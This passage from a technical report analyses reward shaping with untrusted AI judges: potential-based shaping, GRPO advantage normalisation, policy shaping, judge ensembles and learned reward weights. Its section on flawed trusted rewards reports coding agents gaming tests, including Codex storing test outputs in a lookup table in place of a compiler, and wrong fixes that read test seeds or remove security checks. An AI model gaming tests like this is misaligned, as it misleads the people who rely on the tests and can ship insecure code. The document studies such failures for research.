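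| Answer | Sum first, any Φ(x) | Normalise first, Φ(x) = 0.9 | Normalise first, Φ(x) = 0.125 | Normalise first, Φ(x) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 steps | 0.875 | 0.41 | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| Wrong, 4 steps | −0.125 | −0.28 | −0.125 | −0.10 |
| Wrong, 14 steps | −0.125 | 1.27 | −0.125 | −0.35 |

With an overoptimistic judge, the opening of the long wrong answer gets three times the advantage of the correct one. The problem disappears only if the judge's score for the prompt equals the success rate. One fix is to add up each answer's rewards before subtracting any average. Another is to divide the step rewards by a common number without subtracting their mean.

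### Potentials without a trusted reward

The same normalisation appears in a system that has no trusted reward to protect. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (SIOP; Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents without using right answers. The model answers each question several times, and a separate language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. Each group gets a weight based on how many runs reached it and how well the search results support it. A run's final reward is the weight of its answer's group.

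The potential of an unfinished run is this weight times the logarithm of the probability the model gives at that point to answers in the group the run eventually reached. The reward for each turn is the change in potential. Hu and colleagues prove that these changes add up to the last potential minus the first, so they call the reward potential-based. But the last potential isn't zero, so it stays in the return.

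The sum is therefore large for answers that seemed unlikely at the start and likely at the end. Suppose most runs reach an answer with a weight of 0.7, whose probability rises from 60% to 95%. Its turn rewards add up to 0.7 × ln(0.95/0.6), or 0.32. For a rarer answer with a weight of 0.2, whose probability rises from 0.1% to 90%, they add up to 1.36. If the turn rewards and the final reward count equally, the rarer answer scores 0.78 and the common one 0.51, even though the method gives the common answer a higher weight.

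The potential also depends on an answer the run hasn't reached yet, so it doesn't score only the conversation so far. Forbes and colleagues' method for converting bonuses doesn't allow this kind of hindsight. The program also normalises the turn rewards before summing them, so the advantage depends partly on the number of turns left.

On the seven benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with SIOP answered 36.0% of questions exactly right. The better of two earlier methods that also train without correct answers reached 35.3%, and GRPO, which trains with them, reached 37.1%. With 8 billion parameters, SIOP and GRPO both reached 38.8%. SIOP's gain over the methods that also lack correct answers is about one point.

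Hu and colleagues also tested training without step-level credit. They kept the same turn rewards but added them up and gave every token in a run the same advantage, and the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 36.0% to 35.1%. Properly confined turn rewards add up to the same total for every run on a question, so summing them this way would have removed their effect entirely.

SIOP's agents also searched less and wrote shorter answers than agents trained with the earlier methods. Hu and colleagues interpret this as less redundant work. The normalisation could also have contributed, since it favours short runs when the average turn reward is positive, as it probably was here.

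### A bonus for good thinking

Some judges score the quality of a model's reasoning as well as its result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained such a judge, the Thinking Reward Model, on about 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces. All the traces led to correct answers, and another language model had labelled the better one in each pair. During GRPO training, an answer with a judge's score q between 0 and 1 earns

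r = v × (0.8 + 0.2q),

where v is 1 if a program verifies the answer and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong answer gets nothing, and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues claim that this reward has the same optimal policies as v alone. To show this, they use the judge's score as the potential of every prefix of a correct answer and set the prompt's potential to zero. The shaping rewards then add up to the judge's score for the finished answer, which they describe as an advantage because nobody has to score the intermediate steps. Finally, they repeat the standard proof from the Bellman equation.

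But that sum shows that the claim is wrong. The theorem requires a final potential of zero, which would have made the shaping rewards add up to zero. Instead, they add up to the final potential. (The potential also depends on whether the answer will turn out correct, which the prefix doesn't reveal.) As shown above, any reward for text can be written in this form if the final potential can take any value, so the same argument would imply that rewarding exclamation marks in correct answers doesn't change what is optimal.

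The judge's score therefore makes some correct answers earn more than others. A correct answer scored 0.9 earns 0.98 and one scored 0.1 earns 0.82, while v alone would give them the same reward. Zhang and colleagues say in the same paper that the bonus is meant to separate correct traces in this way.

Their results also show that the bonus isn't policy-invariant shaping. Because they give each whole answer a single reward under GRPO, an invariant bonus would have produced the same updates as no bonus. But adding the judge's bonus raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 44.0% to 46.0% on mathematics and from 27.9% to 31.1% on science and general reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 3.8 and 3.9 points. The judge's preferences were evidently useful, and the model learned them because they changed its training objective.

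The bonus still has a weaker guarantee. If a prompt has any correct answer the model can give with certainty, no wrong answer is optimal in training, because a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns at least 0.8. In that case, the optimal policies in training are a subset of the originally optimal ones.

When success is uncertain, the judge can also lower the success rate, as the capped bonus discussed earlier can. Suppose an agent can choose between a method that works 90% of the time and gets a score of 0 from the judge, and one that works 75% of the time and gets a score of 1. A success earns 0.8 with the first method and 1 with the second, so the average rewards are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.75, and training favours the less reliable method. The damage is limited because the best policy in training must succeed at least 80% as often as the best policy under v. The same trade-off can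 arise in ordinary question answering, since a model uses the same parameters for all prompts and can't perfect each answer separately.

Whether choosing among correct answers is harmless depends on how much the verifier checks. For a mathematics problem with a known result, the judge mostly influences style and length. For a program, it could favour code that passes every test but contains a security flaw the tests don't cover. It could also favour answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. The trusted reward is the same for these answers as for sound ones, so it doesn't counteract the judge's preference.

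GRPO makes this influence stronger than the weight of 0.2 suggests. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct, and the judge gives four of them 0.50 and the other four 0.55. Their rewards are 0.90 and 0.91. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.005 gives advantages of −1 and +1, as large as those in a group where half the answers are wrong. Lowering the weight to 0.02 would not change these advantages. Without the judge, all eight would be zero, so once a model always answers a problem correctly, its updates on that problem come only from the judge.

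### Keeping the outcome's advantage

He et al. try to limit a judge's influence on the advantage itself. They argue that models exploit process rewards because these rewards distort the outcome-based advantage. Their method, TP-GRPO, uses a language model to label the steps of a solution, then merges neighbouring steps with the same label into "thoughts", so the labels of successive thoughts alternate.

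In a correct solution, each thought labelled correct earns +c and each one labelled wrong earns −c, except for the last thought, which gets only the normalised outcome reward. For a solution whose thoughts are correct, wrong and correct, the later rewards sum to:

- outcome + c − c = outcome, for tokens in the first thought;
- outcome − c, for tokens in the wrong thought;
- outcome, for tokens in the last thought.

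Tokens in correct thoughts keep exactly the advantage they would have had without the judge. Writing more good steps earns no extra reward, because the program merges them into one thought. In a failed solution, thoughts that led to the final answer keep their full negative advantage. The others get zero because they may have been sound. The program normalises only the outcome reward, so the number of steps left doesn't affect the advantage.

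The judge can thus lower the advantage of a token in a correct solution but never raise it, and it can remove the penalty on a token in a failed solution but never reward it. This limit is useful, but it isn't policy invariance, because the remaining term, −c, depends on whether the current thought is wrong, and so on what the model chooses to write. Wiewiora and colleagues' potentials for actions leave a similar term, which their agent cancels by adding the potential back when it chooses an action. TP-GRPO deliberately keeps the term to discourage mistaken detours, so the judge's feedback again affects which correct solutions the model learns to prefer.

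The judge's influence also grows as the problem becomes easier, because c is a constant times the model's success rate on the problem. If seven of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an outcome advantage of only 0.38. With a constant of 0.5, c is 0.44, so a good thought in a correct solution gets a negative advantage if the judge mislabels it. If all eight are correct, the outcome advantage is zero and only the judge's penalties remain.

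In the experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 28.8% to 33.1% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition after training on 700 problems. Ordinary GRPO reached 32.7% after 4,250 problems. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.7% after 1,070 problems, while GRPO reached 58.7% after 2,000.

These figures overstate the saving. He and colleagues discarded solutions that received no process reward, so the model generated more solutions than the problem counts suggest, and labelling each solution took several calls to the judge. They also considered benchmark results when choosing which checkpoint of the smaller model to report.

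Weaker judges did nearly as well. The small model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 51.6% with a 32-billion-parameter judge, 51.3% with a 4-billion-parameter judge from the same family, and 51.1% with a 12-billion-parameter judge from another family. The judges mainly had to find places where the model itself had pointed out a mistake, which is easier than solving the problem. All three were trying to label the steps correctly, so the comparison doesn't show what a deliberately misleading judge could do.

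## What other uses of a judge leave the optimum alone?

Potential-based shaping limits what a judge can add to the reward. A designer can also keep the judge's scores out of the reward and use them elsewhere, for example to decide which actions the agent tries. Starting values and baselines are two such uses. Others also have guarantees, but each guarantee depends on its own assumptions, and a bad judge can violate some of those assumptions.

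### Advice on which actions to try

Q-learning moves its estimates towards r + γ max Q(s', a'), a target that doesn't depend on who chose the action. This makes it off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while the agent follows another. A judge can therefore choose actions during training, and a table of Q-values still converges to Q*, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

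A judge with full control can stop those visits. Suppose the agent in the three-state task starts all its estimates at −1, and the judge lets it try both actions in s₀ but always makes it stay in s₁. The estimate for going forward from s₁ then never changes from −1, while the estimate for staying there settles at about −0.53. The agent learns to go forward and then stay, for a return of −0.474 instead of 0.9. The judge caused this without supplying a false reward, by keeping one starting estimate from being corrected while the other estimates built on it.

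The usual remedy is to ignore the judge on a random fraction ε of steps and pick an action at random. Every action then still has some chance of being tried, and the guarantee holds for any judge, but it doesn't limit how long learning takes. In the corridor of 20 squares where the wrong action sends the agent back to the start, an agent that acts at random needs about 2.1 million moves to reach the end. If the judge always recommends the wrong action and ε is 0.1, the agent moves forward only 5% of the time and needs about 10²⁶ moves.

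Letting the judge choose actions only in every other episode avoids this. In the remaining episodes, the agent collects roughly the experience it would have collected alone, so a useless judge about doubles the training time.

### Advice from human teachers

Researchers have tried several versions of this idea with human feedback. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) groups them as policy shaping because the advice acts directly on the agent's policy.

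Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, fitted a model H(s, a) to a person's approval and disapproval, then compared four ways of using it. Two of them affect only the choice of action:

- Action biasing picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βH(s, a).
- Control sharing takes the action with the highest H with probability β, and otherwise lets the agent choose.

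The other two methods also change what the agent learns, by adding βH to the reward or to the Q-values used in updates. On Mountain Car and Cart Pole, action biasing and control sharing did best. Knox and Stone concluded that advice works better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the updates. The people giving feedback were trying to help, so these results don't show how the methods handle a bad adviser.

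Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat feedback as evidence. Their method, Advise, receives labels of "right" or "wrong" and assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is optimal, judging by its own labels alone, is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give a 98% probability that the action is best. With C = 0.5, the labels have no effect. The full method also accounts for the labels on the other actions, then multiplies the result by the agent's own estimate of the probability that the action is best.

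In a small version of Pac-Man with labels that were right only 55% of the time, Advise did about as well as an agent without feedback, while action biasing and control sharing did worse. But Advise was given the true value of C, and the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect labels.

A hostile judge can exploit a wrong value of C. Suppose the agent assumes C is 0.8, but the judge calls the best action wrong every time. Each label multiplies the odds against that action by 4, so ten labels make them about a million to one. The agent may then almost never try the action again. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that overestimating C can lead to a suboptimal policy.

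### A language model that guides exploration

*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models to guide an agent trained with SAC. One model reviews the agent's latest behaviour, including images, and decides whether to intervene. The other writes a simple rule as code. In the continuous tasks, the method adds the rule's output to the agent's action and stores the result as training data.

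In Mountain Car, ordinary SAC learned to stay still, which avoids the penalty for accelerating. With a bonus for novelty, the agent found a successful route after about 80,000 steps. The guided agent earned high rewards right after its first intervention, from step 50,000 to 53,000, and kept the strategy afterwards. Guidance that lasted too long hindered the agent's search for better routes.

Ma and colleagues prove that their method converges to the optimal policy if the mixture of agent and guide is at least as good as the agent alone in every state. They consider this condition reasonable because the guide can choose not to intervene. But the designer can't rely on an untrusted judge to make that choice, so the theorem doesn't limit what the judge can do.

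The proof needs this assumption because it evaluates the mixture of agent and guide, but the method's training equations evaluate the agent's own policy, using data from the mixture. If the values are stored in a table, the usual off-policy argument would then require only that the agent keep trying every action in every state.

### Learners that must choose their own actions

*The Actor-Advisor* (2019) points out that policy-gradient methods need actions sampled from the policy they are learning, so they are not off-policy in this sense. These methods include PPO and GRPO, which are used in reinforcement learning for language models.

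Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose an action that earns 1 or one that earns 0.5. As in the earlier example, the gradient is 0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse one. If the agent chooses for itself, the average update is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, which favours the better action. If a judge chooses instead and picks the worse action 90% of the time, the average becomes 0.05 − 0.225 = −0.175, so training favours the worse action even though every reward is correct.

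The program can correct this by multiplying each update by the agent's own probability of the action, divided by the probability with which the action was actually chosen. Here the factors are 5 for the better action and 0.56 for the worse one, which restores the average of 0.125. But the factors multiply over a long run. Ten factors of 5 give almost 10 million, so the updates become extremely noisy.

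*Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by giving a language-model agent a reference plan only when a task is beyond its current ability. The agent trains on guided and unguided runs together so that it learns to work without the plan. *LaGO* (Liu, Huang and Wu, 2026) uses a language model as a soft influence on a policy-gradient agent. Average success rose from 15.1% to 27.2% on one benchmark and from 2.7% to 15.2% on another, and stronger language models gave more effective guidance.

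*Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) avoids the sampling problem by including the language model's suggestion in the agent's observation. The agent still chooses every action and can learn when to ignore the advice. In the hardest of three tasks, the agent's final success rate was 71% higher in relative terms than without suggestions.

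If the agent already sees the full state, and a judge's suggestion affects neither the rewards nor the next state, the same actions are optimal whatever the judge suggests. The agent may still come to depend on the judge. If the suggestions were always right during training, the agent never learned what to do when they are wrong, and a judge that changes later could mislead it.

### Advice that fades

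Policy-invariant explicit shaping, by Behboudian and colleagues, accepts any bonus a judge might give and never adds it to the reward. The agent learns its ordinary Q-values from the trusted reward. In a second table, W(s, a), it estimates the discounted total of the judge's future bonuses. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξW(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/K after each episode, so the judge has no influence after K episodes. (The original version stores W with the opposite sign and subtracts it.)

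The judge's influence must fade because the agent learns with Sarsa, which estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including any effect the judge has on it. Once ξ reaches zero, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner with unusual starting values. However bad the advice was, it then converges to the optimal policy under the usual conditions, which include continued exploration. If exploration ends before the judge's influence does, the agent may keep a suboptimal policy.

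In the 2×2 grid that exposed the flawed conversion method, entering the goal is worth 1, while stepping away first is worth 0.09 plus ξ times the bad judge's bonus of 1. An agent with accurate estimates therefore stops following the bad advice once ξ falls below 0.91, which happens in the second episode with K = 5 and in the sixth with K = 50. Real agents take longer because their estimates start out wrong.

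In the experiments, agents found the optimal policy in this grid despite the bad judge. A good judge sped up learning slightly there, and more clearly in two larger tasks, a 20×20 grid and Cart Pole. The experiments tested those two tasks only with good advice.

Behboudian and colleagues also chose K to suit the judge. In the small grid, the best of the values they tried was 5 for the bad judge and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know the judge's quality can't choose K this way, but can use K to limit how much training a bad judge wastes. In the 20×20 grid, K was 100 and an episode could last 10,000 steps, so a judge that kept the agent from the goal could waste up to a million steps before its influence ended.

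### Several judges at once

A designer with several judges can train a separate learner for each judge's potential, the method used in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2014). This avoids adding together potentials that may cancel each other or differ greatly in scale. All the learners use the same experience, so extra judges require more computation but no more steps in the environment.

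The learners choose actions by vote. With three possible actions, each learner gives 2 points to the action it values most, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Each potential shifts all Q-values in a state by the same amount, so the learners all rank the actions the same way once they have found the optimal values. Before then, their different errors can partly offset each other.

The experiments used Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, so total rewards closer to zero are better. One potential rewarded being further to the right, although the car must first go left to build up speed. The table gives average rewards over 1,000 repetitions of 100 episodes.

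| Learner | First 20% of training | Last 20% of training | Whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −784.7 | −185.1 | −336.3 |
| Position potential | −378.5 | −290.3 | −310.4 |
| Height potential | −594.2 | −182.3 | −283.2 |
| Vote of the two shaped learners | −330.6 | −180.2 | −211.2 |

The position potential helped early in training but still reduced its learner's performance at the end. The vote kept most of the early benefit without the later harm. A second experiment added a much better potential, based on speed. The vote averaged −168.7 over all of training, close to the −158.6 of the speed learner alone.

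Voting can also replace the search for a good scale. In *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) gave each of the three potentials five scales, from 1 to 10,000. In Mountain Car, this larger ensemble did about as well as one with carefully tuned scales.

The guarantee is weaker when learners approximate values instead of storing them in a table, because Q-learning can then diverge. Both papers use an algorithm that converges if the agent's way of collecting experience stays fixed or changes slowly, though the values it converges to may be far from optimal. In the experiments, the agent chose its actions at random throughout training. A bad judge therefore can't block visits, but the agent also gets no help with exploration from a good one. If random behaviour almost never reaches the goal, none of the learners has much to learn from.

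A hostile judge can still sway the vote before its learner has recovered from the bad scores. Suppose two learners rank the actions A, B, C and a third, misled by its judge, ranks them B, C, A. If a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1, A and B tie with 4 points each. If each learner voted only for its favourite, A would win by two votes to one. A judge used at several scales also gets several votes.

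### Advice weighted by its usefulness

Gupta and colleagues, whose 2023 paper analysed shaping as a baseline, propose learning how much weight an extra reward deserves. Their method, BARFI, trains the agent on

w₁(s, a) + w₂(s)R(s, a) + w₃(s)B(s, a),

where R is the trusted reward, B is the judge's bonus and the program learns the weights. An inner loop trains a policy on this mixture. An outer loop then changes the weights to improve the policy's return under the trusted reward alone. If the bonus makes the policy worse, the outer loop can reduce w₃ to zero.

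To do this, the program has to know how a change in the weights w would change the finished policy's parameters θ. Let Δ(θ, w) be the average policy update, which is zero once the inner loop has converged. Differentiating this condition gives

dθ/dw = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂w.

The gradient dJ/dθ measures how the parameters affect the trusted return J. Multiplying it by this matrix gives the direction in which to move the weights. The outer loop also adjusts the discount factor used in training and penalises high discount factors, which favours rewards that give the agent quick feedback.

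In Cart Pole, the bonus rewarded agreement with either a good or a bad policy. In Mountain Car, it rewarded either a good strategy or high speed. Higher scores are better.

| Use of the bonus | Cart Pole, good advice | Cart Pole, bad advice | Mountain Car, good advice | Mountain Car, speed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added directly | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
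| Used as a potential on actions | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Learned weights were the only method that did well in all four cases. However, the last row isn't a fair test of potential-based shaping, because its potentials depended on actions and the agents lacked the correction that such potentials need. This explains why good advice failed in Cart Pole and bad advice succeeded.

Unlike potential-based shaping, BARFI doesn't guarantee that its training reward has the same optimal policies as the trusted reward. It relies on the outer loop to detect when the bonus does harm. If the inner loop converges and the outer loop finds the best weights, the final policy should be about as good as one trained without the judge. It may be slightly worse because the penalty on the discount factor can outweigh a small loss of trusted return.

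The outer loop also needs the agent to earn some trusted reward. If a judge's bonus keeps the agent circling so that it never reaches the goal, every measured trusted return is zero, so the estimate of dJ/dθ is also zero and the weights on the reward don't change. The risk is greatest at the start, because BARFI adds the full bonus directly to the trusted reward during a warm-up period.

### Comparing the guarantees

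The table compares these channels with those from earlier sections.

| Channel | Guarantee | Main assumption | What a hostile judge could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based reward | Same optimal policies | Bounded scores that cancel correctly, with zero at the end | Slow learning, perhaps past the end of training |
| Starting values | Tabular Q-learning converges to Q* | The agent keeps trying every action | Make good actions look bad at first |
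| Policy-gradient baseline | Same average update | Full returns, and a score that ignores the current action | Make updates very noisy |
| Choice of actions | Tabular Q-learning converges to Q* | The agent keeps visiting every state and action | Block those visits or make them extremely rare |
| Suggestions in the observation | Same optimal actions whatever the suggestion | The agent sees the full state, and suggestions don't affect the environment | Earn the agent's reliance, then give bad advice |
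| "Right" and "wrong" labels | Enough labels identify the best action | The program knows how often labels are right | Outweigh the agent's own experience |
| Fading advice | Same optimal policy as without the judge | Exploration continues after the advice ends | Waste the episodes before it ends |
| Vote of shaped learners | All learners have the same optimal policies | Fixed behaviour covers the task, and the learners find the optimal values | Sway the vote before then |
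| Learned reward weights | About as good as ignoring the judge | Both loops succeed, and the agent finds some trusted reward | Keep the agent from finding any |

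## What does the restriction give up, and what can a bad judge still do?

Confinement restricts good judges as well as bad ones. If the trusted reward is wrong and a judge detects the error, the judge's confined feedback still can't change which policies are optimal.

### When the trusted reward is wrong

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report a case where this would matter in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests that checked one feature at a time. A second, hidden set of tests combined the same features and added no new requirements. One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs, and wrote a program that looked up the right output for each test. An earlier version from the same run had been a real compiler.

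| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The search program that directed Codex chose the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. Codex wasn't being trained, but training with the visible score as the trusted reward would also favour the lookup table.

Suppose a judge reads the code and recognises that the lookup table is a trick. Both programs started from the same code, so confined feedback lowers both returns by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the lookup table stays 0.44 ahead of the real compiler. A direct penalty of 0.5 on the lookup table would put the real compiler ahead, by 0.53 to 0.47. But a judge allowed to impose this penalty could also impose it on the real compiler by mistake.

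A confined judge can give the lookup table a low potential, which may delay its discovery. But once the agent tries the lookup table, it receives a reward of 0.97, and the learner corrects for the judge's low score as it would for any other bad forecast. A judge that accurately forecasts the trusted reward does more harm in this case. It gives its highest scores to code that is turning into a lookup table, so the agent finds the shortcut sooner.

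Deliberate tricks like this were rare in SpecBench. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The gap between visible and held-out scores tended to grow with the size of the program.

Tests can also give a wrong program the same reward as a right one. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 bug fixes that were included in an open coding agent's training data because they had passed their tests. When Rajan ran them beside the reference fixes, 19.4% behaved differently in a situation that the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in formatting. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and a second reviewer confirmed nearly all of those and flagged others. One wrong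 fix checked for the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table. Another removed security checks from a service that issues access tokens.

In such a task, the right fix and the wrong fix both earn the full reward, so both are optimal. A confined judge has to leave both optimal, even if it can tell them apart.

The remedy is to change the tests, and therefore the trusted reward itself. AI models can help if something more reliable checks their work. Rajan had a language model write new tests for a group of flawed tasks, and the reference fix failed 61.9% of these tests. A useful test is one that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails, which a computer can check by running it on both. With this check, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the agent's data. The check requires a reference fix, which a new task may not have.

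Adding tests doesn't always help. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

### When the trusted reward leaves something out

A reward can measure the right thing and still omit something people care about. Suppose a coding agent finishes 95% of its tasks with a method that sometimes deletes users' files, and 93% with a method that never does. If the trusted reward counts only finished tasks, the first method is optimal, and it stays optimal however low a confined judge scores the deletions. A direct penalty would make the second method optimal if it lowered the first method's average reward by more than 0.02 per task.

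Developers can instead add a check for deleted files to the trusted reward and use the judge only for feedback on how to finish the task. For values that no program can check, they have to rely on people or an AI judge.

### Tasks with no trusted reward

Some tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, may have no trusted reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, and confinement requires them all to stay optimal. All policies then have the same training return, −Φ(s₀), so training doesn't favor better essays. To get a reward that does, developers can pay people to rate answers, which is slow and expensive, or use the judge's score directly.

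Several recent projects have used the judge's score with good results. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. For each question, a language model used a reference answer to write a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained model's answers with the checklist in view. The trained model's score on HealthBench rose from 8.2% to 31.9%. It reached only 24.9% when GPT-4o-mini scored answers without a checklist or a reference answer. The conference version of the paper (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a relative gain of up to 7% over simple scoring on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. That gain is smaller, but it doesn't depend on an AI model's opinion of the answers.

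Comparisons by people are stronger evidence for open-ended tasks. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 billion parameters to write research plans. A frozen copy of the same model graded each plan against criteria drawn from a published paper. The model being trained couldn't see these criteria. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's to the original model's for 70% of the research goals. A judge therefore doesn't have to be more capable than the model it trains, provided it has better information.

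In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write stories, using Gemini 3 Flash to score each story on six strengths and ten kinds of flaw. Human readers who didn't know which model wrote each story clearly preferred the trained model's stories to the original's, and found them about as good as those of a model three times its size. The training cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge.

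### The cost of using the judge's score directly

Direct use exposes the model to the judge's errors again, and both of these projects had to patch their rewards to fix faults the developers had noticed. In early experiments by Goel and colleagues, the plans grew much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion, so they set a strict length limit. Rajendhran and colleagues found that training for the six strengths produced overwrought prose, so they added a penalty for it. They also corrected the scores of very short stories, which were inflated because the stories contained fewer sentences to criticise.

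The story judge also seems to have kept overrating the model it trained. In pairwise comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash, the trained model was 134 Elo points ahead of the larger model, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 68% of comparisons. But the human readers found the two models close.

A model can satisfy a checklist better while its answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical model before and after training it with their stronger judge. A panel of three leading AI models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the checklists, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

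About 90% of the weight in these checklists rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. Padding was the largest fault in the medical answers, so Goel and colleagues' length limit may partly explain why their experts preferred the trained model. But the tasks also differed, and the medical comparison used no human evaluators.

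The choice of judge matters as well. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with five different judges and got substantially different scores. Averaging the judges' scores didn't beat the best single judge, but they did beat it by giving more weight to confident judges and ignoring answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.

Combining judges works best against errors they don't share. Suppose each of five judges has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and all five overrate long answers by 0.05. Averaging their scores reduces the noise to about 0.045 but still overrates long answers by 0.05. Over many updates the noise largely cancels, while the shared error pushes the model in the same direction every time. Filtering out answers the judges disagree on can't remove the shared error either, because it causes no disagreement.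 Such errors are probably common. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as their strong one, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

The human comparisons show that direct AI reward can work where no trusted reward exists and confinement offers no alternative. But those results hold for particular judges and amounts of training, so someone has to keep checking the answers by other means. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score from the judge kept rising.

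### How long a bad judge can delay learning

Where a trusted reward does exist, a confined judge can still waste a great deal of training. Consider a dead end that gives no reward and has only one action, which leaves the agent where it is until the run ends. The agent learns a table of Q-values, and the judge's score gives the dead end a starting value of 100. As in the earlier dead-end example, each visit multiplies the estimate by 1 − α(1 − γ), which is 0.999 for a learning rate α of 0.1 and γ = 0.99. If another route is worth 1, the agent prefers the dead end until its estimate falls below 1, which takes

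ln(100) / −ln(0.999) ≈ 4,600 visits.

A starting value of 200 adds only about 690 visits (ln(2) / −ln(0.999)). The next table shows how the delay changes with the discount factor at the same learning rate.

| Discount factor | Part of the error left after each visit | Visits to fall from 100 to 1 | Extra visits if the starting value doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 458 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 4,603 | 693 |
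| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 46,049 | 6,931 |

A learner that receives the judge's score as a shaping reward has the same delay. With γ = 0.99, it gains up to 99 points on entering the dead end and then loses 1 point for each step it stays there. It needs thousands of steps to learn that these small losses add up to 100.

Restricting the judge to scores between 0 and 1 doesn't necessarily shorten the delay, because the delay depends only on the ratio of the two values. A fall from 1 to 0.01 also takes about 4,600 visits. A long task can produce such a fall, because with γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 is worth only 0.01 to an agent about 460 steps away from it.

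A hostile judge would do more damage by spreading its errors over many states than by exaggerating the value of one, because the number of errors matters more than their size. If the dead end has four actions that all lead back to it, the agent has to lower four estimates, and the highest keeps the others high. Correcting them takes about 18,400 visits. If the judge gives 1,000 separate dead ends a starting value of 100 each, correcting them one after another takes about 4.6 million visits.

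These figures are exact for a greedy learner with this table and this fixed learning rate. The convergence proofs for tables don't cover neural networks, and the size of the delay in a network has to be measured experimentally. A network might correct many similar dead ends at once, or it might spread the judge's error to states the judge scored correctly. Müller and Kudenko's simulated robots still learned to open the door even when their labels were always wrong, so the delay can be modest.

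The judge can influence what the agent has learned by the time training stops. After 4,000 visits, the estimate for the single dead end is still about 1.8, so an agent whose training ends at that point keeps choosing it. The optimal policies haven't changed, but the agent hasn't learned any of them. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, agents whose judges were close to guessing still lagged behind agents with a hand-written reward on the drawer and door tasks.

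### Which optimal policy the agent learns

When several policies are optimal, the theorem guarantees that all of them stay optimal, but it doesn't determine which one the agent learns. Suppose a coding agent can start on a sound program or on one with a hidden security flaw. Either program passes all the tests and earns a reward of 1. The judge gives the flawed draft a potential of 0.6 and everything else 0. Rewards aren't discounted, and the learning rate is 0.5. The table shows the agent's estimates at the starting point when it uses the judge's scores as initial values.

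| Stage of training | Start the sound program | Start the flawed program |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| After trying each once | 0 | 0.30 |
| After trying the flawed program again | 0 | 0.55 |
| After many more greedy choices | 0 | Close to 1 |

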